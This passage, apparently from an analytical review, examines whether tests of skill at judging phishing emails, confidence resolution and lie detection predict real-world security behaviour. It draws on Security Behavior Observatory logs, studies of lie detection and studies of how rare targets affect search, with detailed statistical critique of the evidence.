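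No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given the same employees both a judgement test and simulated phishing. Yeng and colleagues (2026) ran a real-world phishing experiment with 819 people, about 53% of whom clicked, and paired the clicks with a survey. But the survey measured psychological traits and attitudes rather than skill at judging emails, several of its scales had low internal consistency, and the follow-up analyses had too few participants to be conclusive. Apart from the work by Canfield's group using logs from home computers, the evidence on individuals therefore comes largely from the 182 adults in Florida.

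An employer with a few hundred staff could add to the evidence. Researchers would give staff the test, send them about thirty simulated phishing emails over several months, count each person's clicks, and compare people of similar age. If the true correlation at a given age is −0.13, the study would need about 460 people for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Chen and colleagues recruited more than twice that many at a single university.

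## Does good confidence judgement on a phishing test predict a safer home computer?

Canfield's group looked for signs of deception on people's own computers instead of sending them simulated phishing. Their data came from the Security Behavior Observatory, a study whose volunteers let researchers monitor their home computers. *Deploying the Security Behavior Observatory* describes a system built to follow hundreds of people over several years because most data on security habits had come from short studies of narrow activities.

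The monitoring software recorded web browsing, installed programs, network connections and much else. The volunteers were mostly students and retirees. Ninety-eight of them, aged 19 to 81, joined "a study about email use" and judged the emails in Kelly Harmon's inbox, 38 of which counted towards their scores.

Canfield and colleagues then looked for malicious files and malicious web addresses (URLs). They checked files with VirusTotal, which combines more than 70 virus scanners. Requiring more scanners to agree before calling a file malicious did not significantly change the results. They checked the URLs in each computer's web traffic with Google's Safe Browsing service. Bugs in the monitoring software made counts unreliable, so they recorded each outcome only as a yes or no for each computer.

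Neither outcome shows that anyone fell for a phishing email. The check on web traffic also picks up malicious adverts and images on legitimate pages, so someone could fail it by visiting an ordinary website. Conversely, a person who types a bank password into a fake page may never receive a malicious file.

### Skill at spotting phishing predicted nothing in the logs

In the 2017 paper, Canfield and colleagues scored the test for discrimination and response bias. The volunteers did about as well as an earlier group recruited online, and their scores correlated with their answers to a questionnaire about security intentions. But the scores had no detectable relation to malicious software, URLs or files on their computers.

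This does not contradict the correlation of −0.21 between d′ and susceptibility that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found in Florida, because a link of that size could easily fail to show up in the logs. Of the 93 volunteers whose computers had usable file data, 84 had at least one malicious file. A yes-or-no outcome that lopsided hides most of the differences between people. If the underlying tendency to pick up malicious files follows a normal curve, a correlation of −0.21 with that tendency would appear as about −0.12, and a study of 93 people would detect one that small only about one time in five.

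### Better resolution went with fewer malicious files

Two years later, Canfield and colleagues scored the same people's confidence ratings. Volunteers with better resolution, meaning a larger difference in accuracy between their more and less confident answers, were less likely to have malicious files. The correlation was −0.27 (p = 0.009), or −0.21 (p = 0.04) for resolution on the phishing emails alone.

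The result held up in a logistic regression, a model of the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, that also included the amount of software on the computer and the volunteer's age, gender and education. Adding resolution to the model improved its fit considerably (p = 0.002).

If the finding is right, it matters for selection because it suggests that knowing when to doubt their own judgement protects people even where skill at sorting emails does not. It also fits the argument that people with good resolution check the right messages.

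Some details fit less well. Resolution was unrelated to malicious URLs, although many phishing emails work by getting the reader to follow a link. In the regression, neither resolution on phishing emails alone nor resolution on legitimate emails alone was a significant predictor. In the model that included resolution, the odds of having malicious files fell by about 9% with each year of age, whereas in Florida older people were more susceptible to phishing. Malicious files may therefore have more to do with what people download than with how they treat their email. The amount of software on the computer was a significant predictor in every version of the model.

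Calibration was not a dependable predictor. It had no significant correlation with malicious files, and adding it alone did not improve the model. Calibration and resolution on legitimate emails became significant only when the model included both. Calibration's coefficient rose from 22 to 60, and resolution's fell from −11 to −64. Canfield and colleagues conclude that calibration "may not be a true predictor". The same caution should apply to resolution on legitimate emails, which showed the same pattern.

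Calibration on one kind of email may also partly measure suspicion. In the 2019 paper's full sample, which included people recruited online, participants who expected worse consequences from falling for the emails were better calibrated on phishing emails and worse calibrated on legitimate ones. Canfield and colleagues attributed this to a bias towards calling emails phishing.

### The result depends on nine clean computers

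Of the 93 computers, 84 had malicious files, so the correlation of −0.27 depends on how the owners of the other nine differed from the rest. It implies that those nine owners had higher resolution by about 0.018 on average, or 0.9 standard deviations.

Malicious files are common enough that one or two of the nine could easily have downloaded one. If two of them had resolution scores two standard deviations above the mean, and each had moved to the other group because of one bad download, the correlation would have been about −0.14, which a study of this size can't distinguish from zero.

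The regression is even more fragile. Its coefficient for resolution is −82, with a standard error of 32.5. Multiplying the coefficient by the standard deviation of resolution, 0.02, gives a change in log-odds of −1.64, so a volunteer whose resolution was one standard deviation higher than another's would have about a fifth of the odds of having malicious files. The 95% interval for this reduction in odds runs from a factor of about 1.4 to a factor of about 18.

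A fivefold reduction is implausibly large for a score from 38 emails, and the simple correlation implies a reduction of only a little under threefold. Adding other strong predictors to a logistic regression can legitimately increase a coefficient, but overfitting also increases coefficients. The model had five predictors, and the data included at most nine clean computers. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome per predictor, which here would mean fifty clean computers. With only nine, some combination of predictors can separate the clean computers from the rest almost perfectly by chance, which inflates the coefficients.

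Canfield and colleagues also made several comparisons, which raised the chance of a false positive. They asked how calibration and resolution relate to real-world vulnerability but did not predict that resolution in particular would matter. Each score had three versions (all emails, legitimate emails and phishing emails), and comparing these with malicious files and malicious URLs gives twelve correlations. If no real links existed and the twelve were independent, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one p-value of 0.009 or lower. Adding discrimination and response bias, which the 2017 paper compared with three outcomes, raises this to about 15%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high because the scores overlap. The result could still be real, but it is much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.009 from a single planned test would be.

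### How much resolution would people show by chance?

The earlier chance formula for five bands comes from adding up the effect of luck in each confidence band. Suppose a person has the same probability q of being right about every email, however confident they are.

In a band with n emails, the share the person gets right will differ from q by luck, and the square of that difference averages q(1 − q)/n. The resolution formula multiplies each band's squared difference by n/N, where N is the number of emails in the whole test. The n cancels, so each band adds q(1 − q)/N on average, however many emails it holds. The average total is q(1 − q)/N less than the sum of these amounts, because the formula compares each band with the person's overall accuracy, which comes from the same answers, instead of with q.

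Canfield and colleagues sorted confidence into six bands, five running from 50–59% to 90–99% and a sixth for 100%. The table compares their results for all 250 participants with the averages expected by chance, allowing for differences in participants' accuracy.

| Emails scored | By chance, four bands used | By chance, six bands used | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
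| 19 legitimate | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 19 phishing | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

If everyone used all six confidence bands, chance would account for nearly all the resolution on the full test. Most people probably used fewer, because they seldom gave low ratings, so some of the resolution is likely to be real. This is clearest for the phishing emails, where people were noticeably more accurate when certain than when they said they were guessing.

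Even there, judging by the table, the effect looks smaller than it does in the published averages. Canfield and colleagues report better resolution on phishing emails than on legitimate ones, but chance alone would produce between a third and a half of that difference. This is because people were right about 58% of the phishing emails and 76% of the legitimate ones, and luck has more effect when accuracy is closer to 50%.

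The spread of scores matters more than the average for predicting who has malicious files. If nobody had any insight, luck alone would give scores on the full test a standard deviation of about 0.013 with four bands and 0.017 with six. The actual standard deviation was 0.02. Luck could therefore account for about half to three-quarters of the variance between people, which would put the score's reliability at roughly 0.5 or lower. This range is rough because the published standard deviation has only one significant figure.

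Canfield and colleagues also found no relationship between people's resolution on phishing emails and their resolution on legitimate ones. This suggests that resolution is not a general skill, or that the test measures it poorly. If people rely on different knowledge for the two kinds of email, as Canfield and colleagues believe, an employer would need to measure each kind of resolution separately, using half as many emails for each.

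These figures are a reason to doubt the correlation of −0.27. Correcting for the lopsided outcome would strengthen it to about −0.47. If resolution had a reliability of 0.5, correcting for that as well would give about −0.66, before any allowance for errors in the logs. A similar correction to the Florida results gave only about −0.38, even though the test and the field measure there both concerned phishing. It is more likely that luck exaggerated the correlation than that resolution is so strongly related to malicious files.

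### Using more of the scale raises the score

On the full test, someone with no insight would score about 0.006 on average if they used two bands and about 0.028 if they used six. That difference is larger than the standard deviation between participants.

This could also explain the nine clean computers. Their owners' average lead of 0.018 is what we would expect by chance from people who used about three more bands than everyone else. Perhaps cautious people make finer distinctions on a confidence scale and are also more careful about what they download. The score would then predict real behaviour, but an employer using it would be selecting people for how they fill in a scale. Canfield and colleagues have posted their data and code, so anyone can check this by counting the bands each volunteer used.

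Meteorologists have studied this problem because they score forecasts with the same formulas. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard method makes calibration look worse than it is, and can make resolution look either better or worse. (They call calibration "reliability", which has nothing to do with the reliability of a test.) They prove that no method can remove the bias completely, and offer one that reduces it. In the notation used for the Brier score earlier, their corrected version is

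corrected resolution = resolution − (1/N) × Σ o(1 − o) × n/(n − 1) + ō(1 − ō)/(N − 1)

where the sum covers only bands with at least two answers. The first correction removes the luck expected within each band, and the second puts back the part that the overall accuracy shares.

Ana, the invented candidate who got three of five emails right when 60% confident and all five right when 100% confident, had a resolution of 0.04. The first correction subtracts 0.03 and the second adds about 0.018, leaving about 0.028. Ben was 80% confident about every email, and his resolution stays at 0 after the corrections.

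Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the standard and corrected resolution scores on artificial forecasts with a known resolution of about 0.029. He ran 100 trials of 250 forecasts each. The standard score was too high by 0.0032 on average, or about 11%, while the corrected score was too low by 0.0003.

However, the corrected scores varied slightly more from trial to trial than the standard ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.0085. The correction removes most of the advantage of using more bands but none of the luck in an individual's score. It also leaves out any band with only one answer, which short tests often produce. An employer who applied it would get a fairer average for a group of candidates but couldn't rank them much better.

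Yaniv, Yates and Smith (1991) had already proposed a remedy in *Measures of discrimination skill in probabilistic judgment*, an unbiased index based on the same resolution formula. The index can be read as the percentage of variance a judge accounts for. Li and colleagues adapted their example of three people judging 50 emails from that article, but scored their own participants with the uncorrected formula, as Canfield's group did. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) warns that an assessment based only on the uncorrected terms will mislead.

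### Do noisy logs make the finding stronger?

Canfield and colleagues describe their result as weak and point out that there was little variation to predict because so few computers were clean. They also call the logs a very noisy measure of vulnerability. Whether a computer has malicious files depends partly on how new it is, which browser its owner uses and whether it updates automatically. In their abstract, they leave out these reservations and report only that participants with better resolution were less likely to have malicious files.

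The point about noise is correct but limited. Random errors in the logs would weaken a real link on average, so finding no link with URLs, or with discrimination, is poor evidence that none exists.

When a small study finds a link despite noisy logs, the real link is not necessarily stronger than the one measured. With 93 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the expected correlation in the logs is really −0.12, most studies of this size will miss it, and those that find it will overstate it by at least two-thirds. Noise in the logs makes this worse, because it weakens the expected correlation without lowering the threshold for significance.

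Canfield and colleagues suggest returning to the Observatory, which by 2019 had more participants and better software and might be able to supply counts of malicious files. If researchers again recorded only whether each person had malicious files, and nine in ten again did, they would need about 530 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an underlying correlation of −0.21. With a count that captured the underlying differences well, they would need about 175. They would also have to decide beforehand to test corrected resolution against malicious files, so that they could not run a dozen tests and report the best result.

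### Past victims had better resolution

The other phishing study that scored resolution also asked about harm, and its result points in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues asked 592 people whether anyone had used, or tried to use, their credit cards, accounts or personal information without permission. Those who reported more of this had slightly better resolution. After adjustment for eleven other factors, resolution was 0.1 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in past victimisation (p = 0.017).

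Li and colleagues treat past victimisation as a kind of experience that improves resolution. A person who has had a card stolen, for example, may well learn which messages to check more carefully. The link therefore need not mean that good resolution gets people into trouble. Experience of buying and banking online was also associated with better resolution, somewhat more strongly than victimisation was.

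The questions are also a poor measure of who falls for phishing. None of the three mentions phishing, although Li and colleagues label the answers "prior victimization of phishing attack". Someone whose card number leaked from a shop's database would count as a victim, and so would someone whose bank blocked the fraud.

Average resolution on this 16-email test was 0.041, and people with no insight who used four bands would average 0.040. Together, the twelve factors explained less than 4% of the variance in resolution after adjustment for the number of factors. Canfield's group tested a different set of seven factors, including age, education and time spent on each email, which explained essentially none of the variance. These results would be expected if most of the differences between people's scores were due to luck, but the studies may also have measured the wrong factors.

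If experience does improve resolution, it will be hard to show that resolution protects anyone in studies that measure resolution and past fraud at the same time. Some people with good resolution will have avoided fraud because of it, while others will have gained it by being defrauded, so the two effects will partly cancel. Researchers could separate them by measuring resolution first and then recording who is defrauded over the following months.

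Asking candidates how good they are at this would not make it easier to measure. Li and colleagues also had people rate their ability to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. Those who rated themselves highly had no better calibration or resolution than those who did not.

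## Does skill at spotting one kind of deception carry over to others?

The email test can help an employer choose supervisors or red-teamers only if people who do well on it also do well with deceptions it does not contain. That would follow if some people had a general skill at detecting deception. Psychologists have looked for such a skill for decades, mostly by asking people to judge whether strangers are lying.

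### Liars are harder to judge than emails

In a typical experiment, participants watch video clips of people lying or telling the truth and judge each one. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, so they leaned towards believing people.

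Putting those averages into the formula for d′ gives about 0.2. The same calculation gives about 0.9 for Canfield's participants.

Deceptive emails are probably easier to spot than lies because they often contain something a reader can check, such as a misspelt web address, while lies have no sign as dependable. *Why Professionals Fail to Catch Liars and How They Can Improve* (Vrij) draws on reviews of more than 150 studies and concludes that no verbal, nonverbal or physiological cue is unique to lying. Gaze aversion and fidgeting, which most people expect from liars, don't appear to be related to lying.

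People do catch lies when they know the facts. Vrij describes a murder suspect who told detectives in detail about his afternoon at a village market. The detectives caught the lie because they knew there had been no market that day, but that knowledge would not help them with the next suspect. Much of the skill in an email test may be similarly specific. Knowing how to read a web address helps people spot phishing, but not a dishonest job applicant.

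### How much of the difference between judges is luck?

Some judges in these experiments score well above 54%, but some would do so even if everyone had the same ability. If each judge has a probability p of being right about each of N clips, luck alone spreads their scores with a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Real differences in skill add to that:

observed variance = variance in real skill + p(1 − p)/N

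Suppose judges average 54% on a test of 20 clips and their scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points for real skill, so a judge who scores 78% is probably much closer to average than the score suggests.

Bond and DePaulo (2006) report that judges were, on average, about four percentage points more accurate than guessing, or about 0.4 standard deviations of the differences between judges. One standard deviation is therefore about ten points. Luck alone would produce that much spread on a test of 25 clips.

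In 2008 the same two researchers reviewed 247 studies to examine individual judges. After allowing for chance, they found that judges differed little from one another and that liars differed more. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, individual judges' scores peaked at about 75%, no higher than the best scores that guessing would have produced. For example, if 50 people guess at 20 clips each, there is a 65% chance that at least one gets 75% or more right.

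The finding about liars means a score depends heavily on whose clips a person sees, just as an email test score depends on which emails the test contains.

Repeating the test is another way to look for stable skill. Leach and colleagues (2009), in *The reliability of lie detection performance*, had university students judge clips in two sessions a week apart. Students' performance was highly reliable when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about something they had done wrong. But when the clips showed adults giving true or made-up accounts, scores on the two versions of the test were not significantly correlated. So people may differ reliably in how they judge some material, but students' scores on one set of adults' stories were little help in predicting their scores on the next.

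The largest body of research on detecting deception therefore offers little support for a general skill that an email test could measure. People may still differ in how well they judge emails. Canfield's test had a reliability of 0.59, which is consistent with real differences.

### Are there rare experts?

An average can hide a few exceptional people. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman searched for them among thousands of people and eventually reported finding about 50, whom they called "wizards" of deception detection. To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on two or more of three tests on which average scores were close to 50%. Bond and Uysal disputed that there was good evidence for wizards.

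The strength of the claim depends on how many people would qualify by luck. The table assumes that each test has ten clips and that everyone takes all three tests.

| Real accuracy | Chance of 8 or more on one test | Chance of qualifying | Qualifiers per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5.5% | 0.9% | about 90 |
| 54% (average) | 8.9% | 2.2% | about 220 |
| 80% (expert) | 68% | 76% | about 7,600 |

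If 10,000 people of average ability took the tests, about 220 would qualify as experts. If one in a thousand, or ten of the 10,000, were instead real experts, seven or eight of them would qualify, making up only about 3% of everyone who did.

Testing the qualifiers again on new material would help separate skill from luck. With 40 new clips and the same 80% standard, four or five of the genuine experts would pass, and probably none of the lucky ones. A later search by another researcher did include a second round of tests. Students and law enforcement staff judged videotaped statements by paroled felons, and two correctional officers stood out, with over 80% accuracy in the first round and 90% in the second. Two people are not many, but high scores in both rounds are much better evidence of skill than one high score picked from thousands.

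None of the 50 experts was a college student, although the search included thousands of students. O'Sullivan's side can also cite this as evidence that the experts weren't just lucky, since some students should have qualified by luck too. But if 3,000 students had taken all three ten-clip tests, at least 26 should have qualified by guessing. Finding none suggests that few students took the second and third tests, or that the real procedure was stricter than the table assumes. We can't tell how many experts to expect by chance without knowing how many people from each group took each test.

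An employer would have the same problem on a smaller scale. The best score among 200 applicants comes partly from skill and partly from having 200 chances to be lucky, so the top scorer will usually do less well next time.

### Police officers and real suspects

Many of the experiments used students telling unimportant lies in a laboratory. Researchers who believe that lie detection is a skill often object that serious lies give people more to notice, because the liar is afraid or has to think hard.

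Professionals are little better than laypeople at detecting lies in laboratory studies. Vrij reports that police officers, CIA agents and similar groups averaged 55% accuracy across ten studies, against 57% for laypeople, although the professionals often felt more confident. In one experiment, members of the US Secret Service scored 64%, while police officers and polygraph examiners scored 56% and students 53%.

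Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004), in *Detecting true lies*, used more realistic material. They showed 99 police officers 54 truths and lies that suspects had told in videotaped police interviews. The officers were right 65% of the time, which is clearly better than 55%. But the study tested only police officers, so we can't tell whether they were more skilled than other people or the lies were easier to spot.

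Police have failed to detect other high-stakes lies. *The truth about lies* (2010), a review, describes an experiment in which officers judged televised pleas, some of them dishonest, and did no better than chance. It also reports that psychopaths, who lie often and tend to reoffend, are more than twice as likely as other offenders to get parole after an interview. This is only indirect evidence, because parole boards weigh more than honesty. *Police officers' beliefs* (Wright Whelan and Wheatcroft, 2017) is more favourable, stating that findings consistently suggest police officers can detect high-stakes deception. Together, these results suggest that accuracy depends on the kind of high-stakes lie.

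For selection, differences among the officers matter more than their average. Officers who considered themselves experienced at interviewing suspects tended to be more accurate, as did those who mentioned cues in the suspect's story. Vrij adds that officers did worse the more they believed in the signs of lying that police manuals describe. Luck alone would not easily explain these correlations, which also suggest that knowledge about suspects' stories helped. Across the laboratory studies in the 2008 review, experienced judges had no advantage over inexperienced ones, which would make sense if experience mainly helps people spot the kind of lie they have experience of.

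### Does confidence help with lies?

If knowing when to doubt a verdict were a general ability, it should show up when people judge liars too.

*The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' confidence and their accuracy, which was not significantly different from zero. More confident judges were, however, more likely to believe people, whether or not those people were telling the truth. An interviewer who picked the most confident judges would therefore get people who were more trusting but no more accurate.

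But that correlation compares people with each other. It doesn't measure resolution, which is whether one person's confident verdicts are more accurate than the same person's hesitant ones. Smith and Leach (2019) make this objection to the older research in *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions*. They argue from signal detection theory that if people can tell liars from truth-tellers at all, their more confident verdicts should be more accurate. They found that high-confidence decisions about whether someone was lying were right more often than low-confidence ones.

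In *The confidence-accuracy relation*, Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) reanalysed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants, using several measures from earlier research. None of the studies showed a relation between confidence and accuracy on any of these measures.

The two results differ less than they appear to, because signal detection theory predicts only a tiny relation between confidence and accuracy when d′ is 0.2. In the model, a person should be most confident about impressions far from the midpoint between honest and deceptive items. About one impression in twenty is two or more standard deviations away. At two standard deviations, a person with a d′ of 0.2 who used confidence ideally would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% at the midpoint. With a d′ of 0.9, as in the email test, the figure would be about 86%.

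Even someone who used confidence ideally would have a resolution of only about 0.001 for lies under the Brier formula, roughly a twentieth of what chance alone can produce on Canfield's test. Researchers could easily miss an effect that small, and would be more likely to find it with lies that people can detect fairly well. The evidence from lie detection therefore cannot show whether resolution is a general ability. But a reviewer's confidence is of little use wherever they can barely tell honest from deceptive items, however useful it was on emails.

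### What would carry over?

The most direct evidence for a general skill at catching liars comes from *The ability to detect deceit generalizes across different types of high-stake lies* (Frank and Ekman, 1997). In two experiments, people who were better at detecting lies in one high-stakes situation tended to be better in another. People who detected lies more accurately also tended to be better at identifying very brief facial expressions of emotion. Frank and Ekman conclude that serious lies produce visible signs of emotion and that some people are good at noticing them.

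With Leach's adult clips, by contrast, scores did not carry over even to more clips of the same kind. Perhaps skilled people can find enough cues in serious lies but not in ordinary ones. Even if Frank and Ekman are right, their explanation gives an employer no reason to use an email test, because skill at reading faces gives no advantage with the text and links of a written message, or vice versa.

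Two tests can also correlate without sharing any skill at detecting deception. Generally suspicious people catch more lies and more phishing emails, though comparing d′ on both tests removes most of that effect. The effect of general reasoning ability is harder to remove. Verbal analogies scores correlated at 0.44 with overall email accuracy, according to a rough calculation from Kleitman's data. If reasoning correlated at 0.3 with a second deception test, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.13 between the two deception tests.

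A small correlation between email and lie-detection scores wouldn't prove much either. Suppose true skill at judging liars has a standard deviation of three percentage points. A test with 20 clips would then have a reliability of about 0.07. If the email test has a reliability of 0.6 and the two skills truly correlate at 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.10. Researchers would need nearly 800 people for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from zero. Raising the lie test's reliability to 0.6 would take more than 400 clips.

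### Scams and false news

Scams and false news are fairer comparisons with phishing because they often deceive through written messages. They also present the same difficulty in deciding what counts as being deceived.

A questionnaire about scams may ask about habits, such as whether a person answers calls from unknown numbers. Someone who never answers them is safe from telephone scams even if they can't recognise one, so such a scale could predict losses well without measuring judgement. Recorded losses are also an imperfect check, because they depend on how much money people have and whether a scammer ever reached them. Sending everyone the same imitation scam avoids both problems, but one imitation scam yields only one yes-or-no result per person, so its reliability is low, like that of a single simulated phishing email.

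Tests of news discernment, such as the Misinformation Susceptibility Test, ask people to tell true news from false. The matching behaviour outside the test is what people read or share, but people can share a story they doubt because it is funny, or believe one without sharing it. Who looks more gullible also depends on how researchers measure sharing. Someone who shares 200 stories, 5% of them false, has spread ten false stories, while someone who shares ten, half of them false, has spread five. The first person looks more gullible if researchers count false stories, but the second does if they use the proportion of each person's shared stories that are false, which is closer to what the test measures.

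Neither comparison would answer the employer's question unless the same people also took an email test. Studies that test the same people on several kinds of deception seem to be scarce, but they need not be large. If a news test were as reliable as an email test, at 0.6, and the two skills truly correlated at 0.5, the expected correlation between scores would be 0.30, and a study of about 85 people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers would also need to give everyone a reasoning test, to find out how much of the correlation reflects reasoning ability, which an employer could measure without either deception test.

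## What differs between the test and real conditions?

People who take an email test expect phishing, have nothing else to do and usually read the mail of an invented person. At work, phishing is rare and unannounced, and the messages concern the reader's own job. People will probably catch less phishing at work than in the test, but this alone doesn't make the test useless for choosing between candidates. If every candidate's detection rate is 20 percentage points lower at work, the best candidate in the test is still the best. The ranking changes only if the change in conditions affects some candidates more than others.

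### Phishing is rare in real mail

Suppose someone catches 80% of phishing emails and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. In a test with 500 of each, this person flags 450 emails, of which 400 (89%) are phishing. If only 1% of 1,000 real emails are phishing, the same person catches eight of the ten phishing emails and wrongly flags 99 honest ones, so only about 7% of the flagged emails are phishing.

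The person's skill is the same in both cases, but a low base rate can change who performs better. A more trusting colleague with the same d′ of 2.12 might wrongly flag only 1% of honest mail and catch 42% of phishing.

| | First person | Trusting colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing caught | 80% | 42% |
| Honest mail wrongly flagged | 10% | 1% |
| Right answers, 50% phishing | 85% | 70% |
| Right answers, 1% phishing | 90% | 98% |
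| Alarms that are right, 50% phishing | 89% | 98% |
| Alarms that are right, 1% phishing | 7% | 30% |

The first person gets more answers right in the test, but the colleague gets more right with real mail, despite missing more than half the attacks. Ranking candidates by d′ avoids this reversal, but only if people judge emails the same way when phishing is rare.

People who catch deception in a test may not catch it in real conditions, where it may be rarer. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people say whether an image contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Training doesn't prevent this, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect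 with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

People can miss more targets when targets are rare without being careless or less skilled. In the signal detection model, someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should raise their threshold for calling an email phishing as phishing becomes rarer, because a larger share of suspicious-looking emails are then legitimate. At a base rate of 1%, a person with a d′ of 2.12 who does this perfectly will catch only about one phishing email in seven. That is a bad policy if a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

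*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons between searches with rare targets and searches with about 50% targets. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while d′ showed no reliable change. The real shift in thresholds may be smaller, because small studies tended to find larger shifts and the researchers had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons they identified. If rarity changes thresholds but not d′, a ranking by d′ from a balanced test should still hold when targets are rare.

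Phishing may be harder to detect when it is rare than in a test where half the emails are phishing. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 emails in a simulated clerical job and made 1%, 5% or 20% of them attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. That could be a change in participants' threshold for calling an email an attack, but Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that rare phishing can also lower d′, a measure of how well people distinguish phishing from legitimate email. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels throughout, so it is unclear whether d′ would fall as much for better judges. If it would fall less, a balanced test would understate their advantage when phishing is rare.

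Caruso and colleagues also found that thresholds rose more when people learned after each image whether they had been right. They describe other experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback. In those, thresholds fell as one kind of item became rarer, and people began to count borderline cases as belonging to it. Office workers seldom find out which emails they misjudged, so their thresholds may rise less than those of people in laboratory searches. A test that marks each answer immediately would therefore be a poor match for their working conditions.

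### Do the same people find rare targets?

The best evidence on rankings again comes from visual search. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. A T appeared in half of the displays in one set and 10% of those in the other. The students found 58% of the Ts in the first set and 40% in the second. Their scores on the two sets (hits minus false alarms) correlated at 0.67, so two students picked at random would rank in the same order on both about 73% of the time.

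Some of the change in ranking was due to chance, because each set contained only 27 Ts. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would raise the correlation to about 0.8. So the ranking stayed mostly the same after a change that made everyone miss more Ts.

Persistence seems to explain part of what remains. Students who searched longer before deciding that a display had no T scored better when Ts were rare. Short tests of visual memory, sustained attention and control of attention also helped to predict scores on rare targets, as did introversion, but none of these significantly predicted scores on common targets. They added little to the balanced search, which alone accounts for about 45% of the variance in scores on rare targets. All five predictors together account for 52%.

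Peltier and Becker suggest that employers could use a balanced search instead of a realistic one, which would take thousands of trials. Realistic email tests would also be long. At a base rate of 1%, a test with 20 phishing emails would need 2,000 emails in total, which would take over eight hours at the pace of Pehlivanoglu's participants.

A test with a 10% base rate may work less well as a substitute for real conditions when people are checking email than when they are searching for the letter T. Attacks make up far less than 10% of real mail, and finding a T takes patience but, unlike spotting an attack, no knowledge of how attackers write. Sawyer and Hancock's design can't show whether the substitute works for email, because at a 1% attack rate each person sees only three attacks in 300 emails, which is enough to compare groups but not to rank individuals. To find out, researchers would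 need to give the same people both a balanced test and a long run of mostly honest email.

### Being told to look for phishing

In a judgement test, people decide whether an email is phishing. At work, they are usually deciding what to do with an email and may not think about phishing at all. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, separated the two decisions in two online experiments. In the first, participants both judged whether emails were phishing and chose what to do with them. The researchers varied the order of these tasks and whether they told participants the base rate. In the second, each participant did only one of the tasks.

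Participants performed differently when judging emails than when acting on them, but the order of the tasks and the notice about the base rate made no detectable difference. An employer therefore can't treat a score for judging emails as a measure of what people would do with them. In every condition, participants with a higher d′ were more confident, and those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. This is weak evidence that similar people do well at both tasks. A correlation between each person's two scores would be better evidence, and the first experiment collected the data needed to calculate one.

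Choosing an action in a study still differs from receiving phishing without expecting it. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Vision* that people become more alert when they know a study is about phishing. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) accept that possibility in *SoK*, a review of 45 papers, but add that participants may be less cautious than usual because their mistakes have no real consequences. Few experiments seem to have warned a random half of their participants and compared the two halves, and it isn't obvious which half would be more careful.

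A direct question can also change how people reach a decision. When Jayatilaka, Arachchilage and Babar (2024) piloted a study for *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails*, they asked people how legitimate each email seemed, and people gave a quick verdict and then looked for reasons to defend it. People talked more openly about what they would do when asked how they felt about receiving the email instead. This is only the researchers' impression from two pilots, but it suggests that a test can prompt a judgement people would not otherwise have made.

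If a warning made everyone equally more suspicious, it would leave a ranking by d′ alone. The trouble is that a warning also makes everyone check, and people may differ in how often they check without one. In a simple model,

share of phishing caught = share of emails checked × share recognised when checked

In an invented example, two candidates, Carla and Dev, differ in how often they check their email for phishing. Carla recognises 90% of phishing emails when she checks, but she checks only one email in five. Dev recognises 70% and checks half of his. In a test, where both check every email, Carla catches 90% and Dev catches 70%. At work, she catches 18% and he catches 35%.

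Under this model, a good test could still have only a weak link with behaviour. As a made-up example, suppose people recognise 60% of phishing on average and check 30% of their mail, each with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that the two rates are unrelated. Even a perfect test of recognition would then correlate only about 0.44 with the share of phishing people catch, and unreliable measures would weaken the correlation further. People who recognise phishing well may also check more often, which would strengthen the link.

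### Relevance and workload

Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to office work in *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility*. They asked 26 students and university staff to stand in for a sick colleague who was organising an event. Participants read emails in an imitation of Gmail and copied details into a spreadsheet. They had 15 emails in one 15-minute session and 30 in the other, and each session included two phishing emails. The researchers asked them to report anything suspicious but told them only afterwards that the study was about phishing.

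Most participants did little checking. They hovered over links, which reveals the real web address, in only about one email in ten. When the researchers later showed them the phishing emails, no one mentioned checking a link's address.

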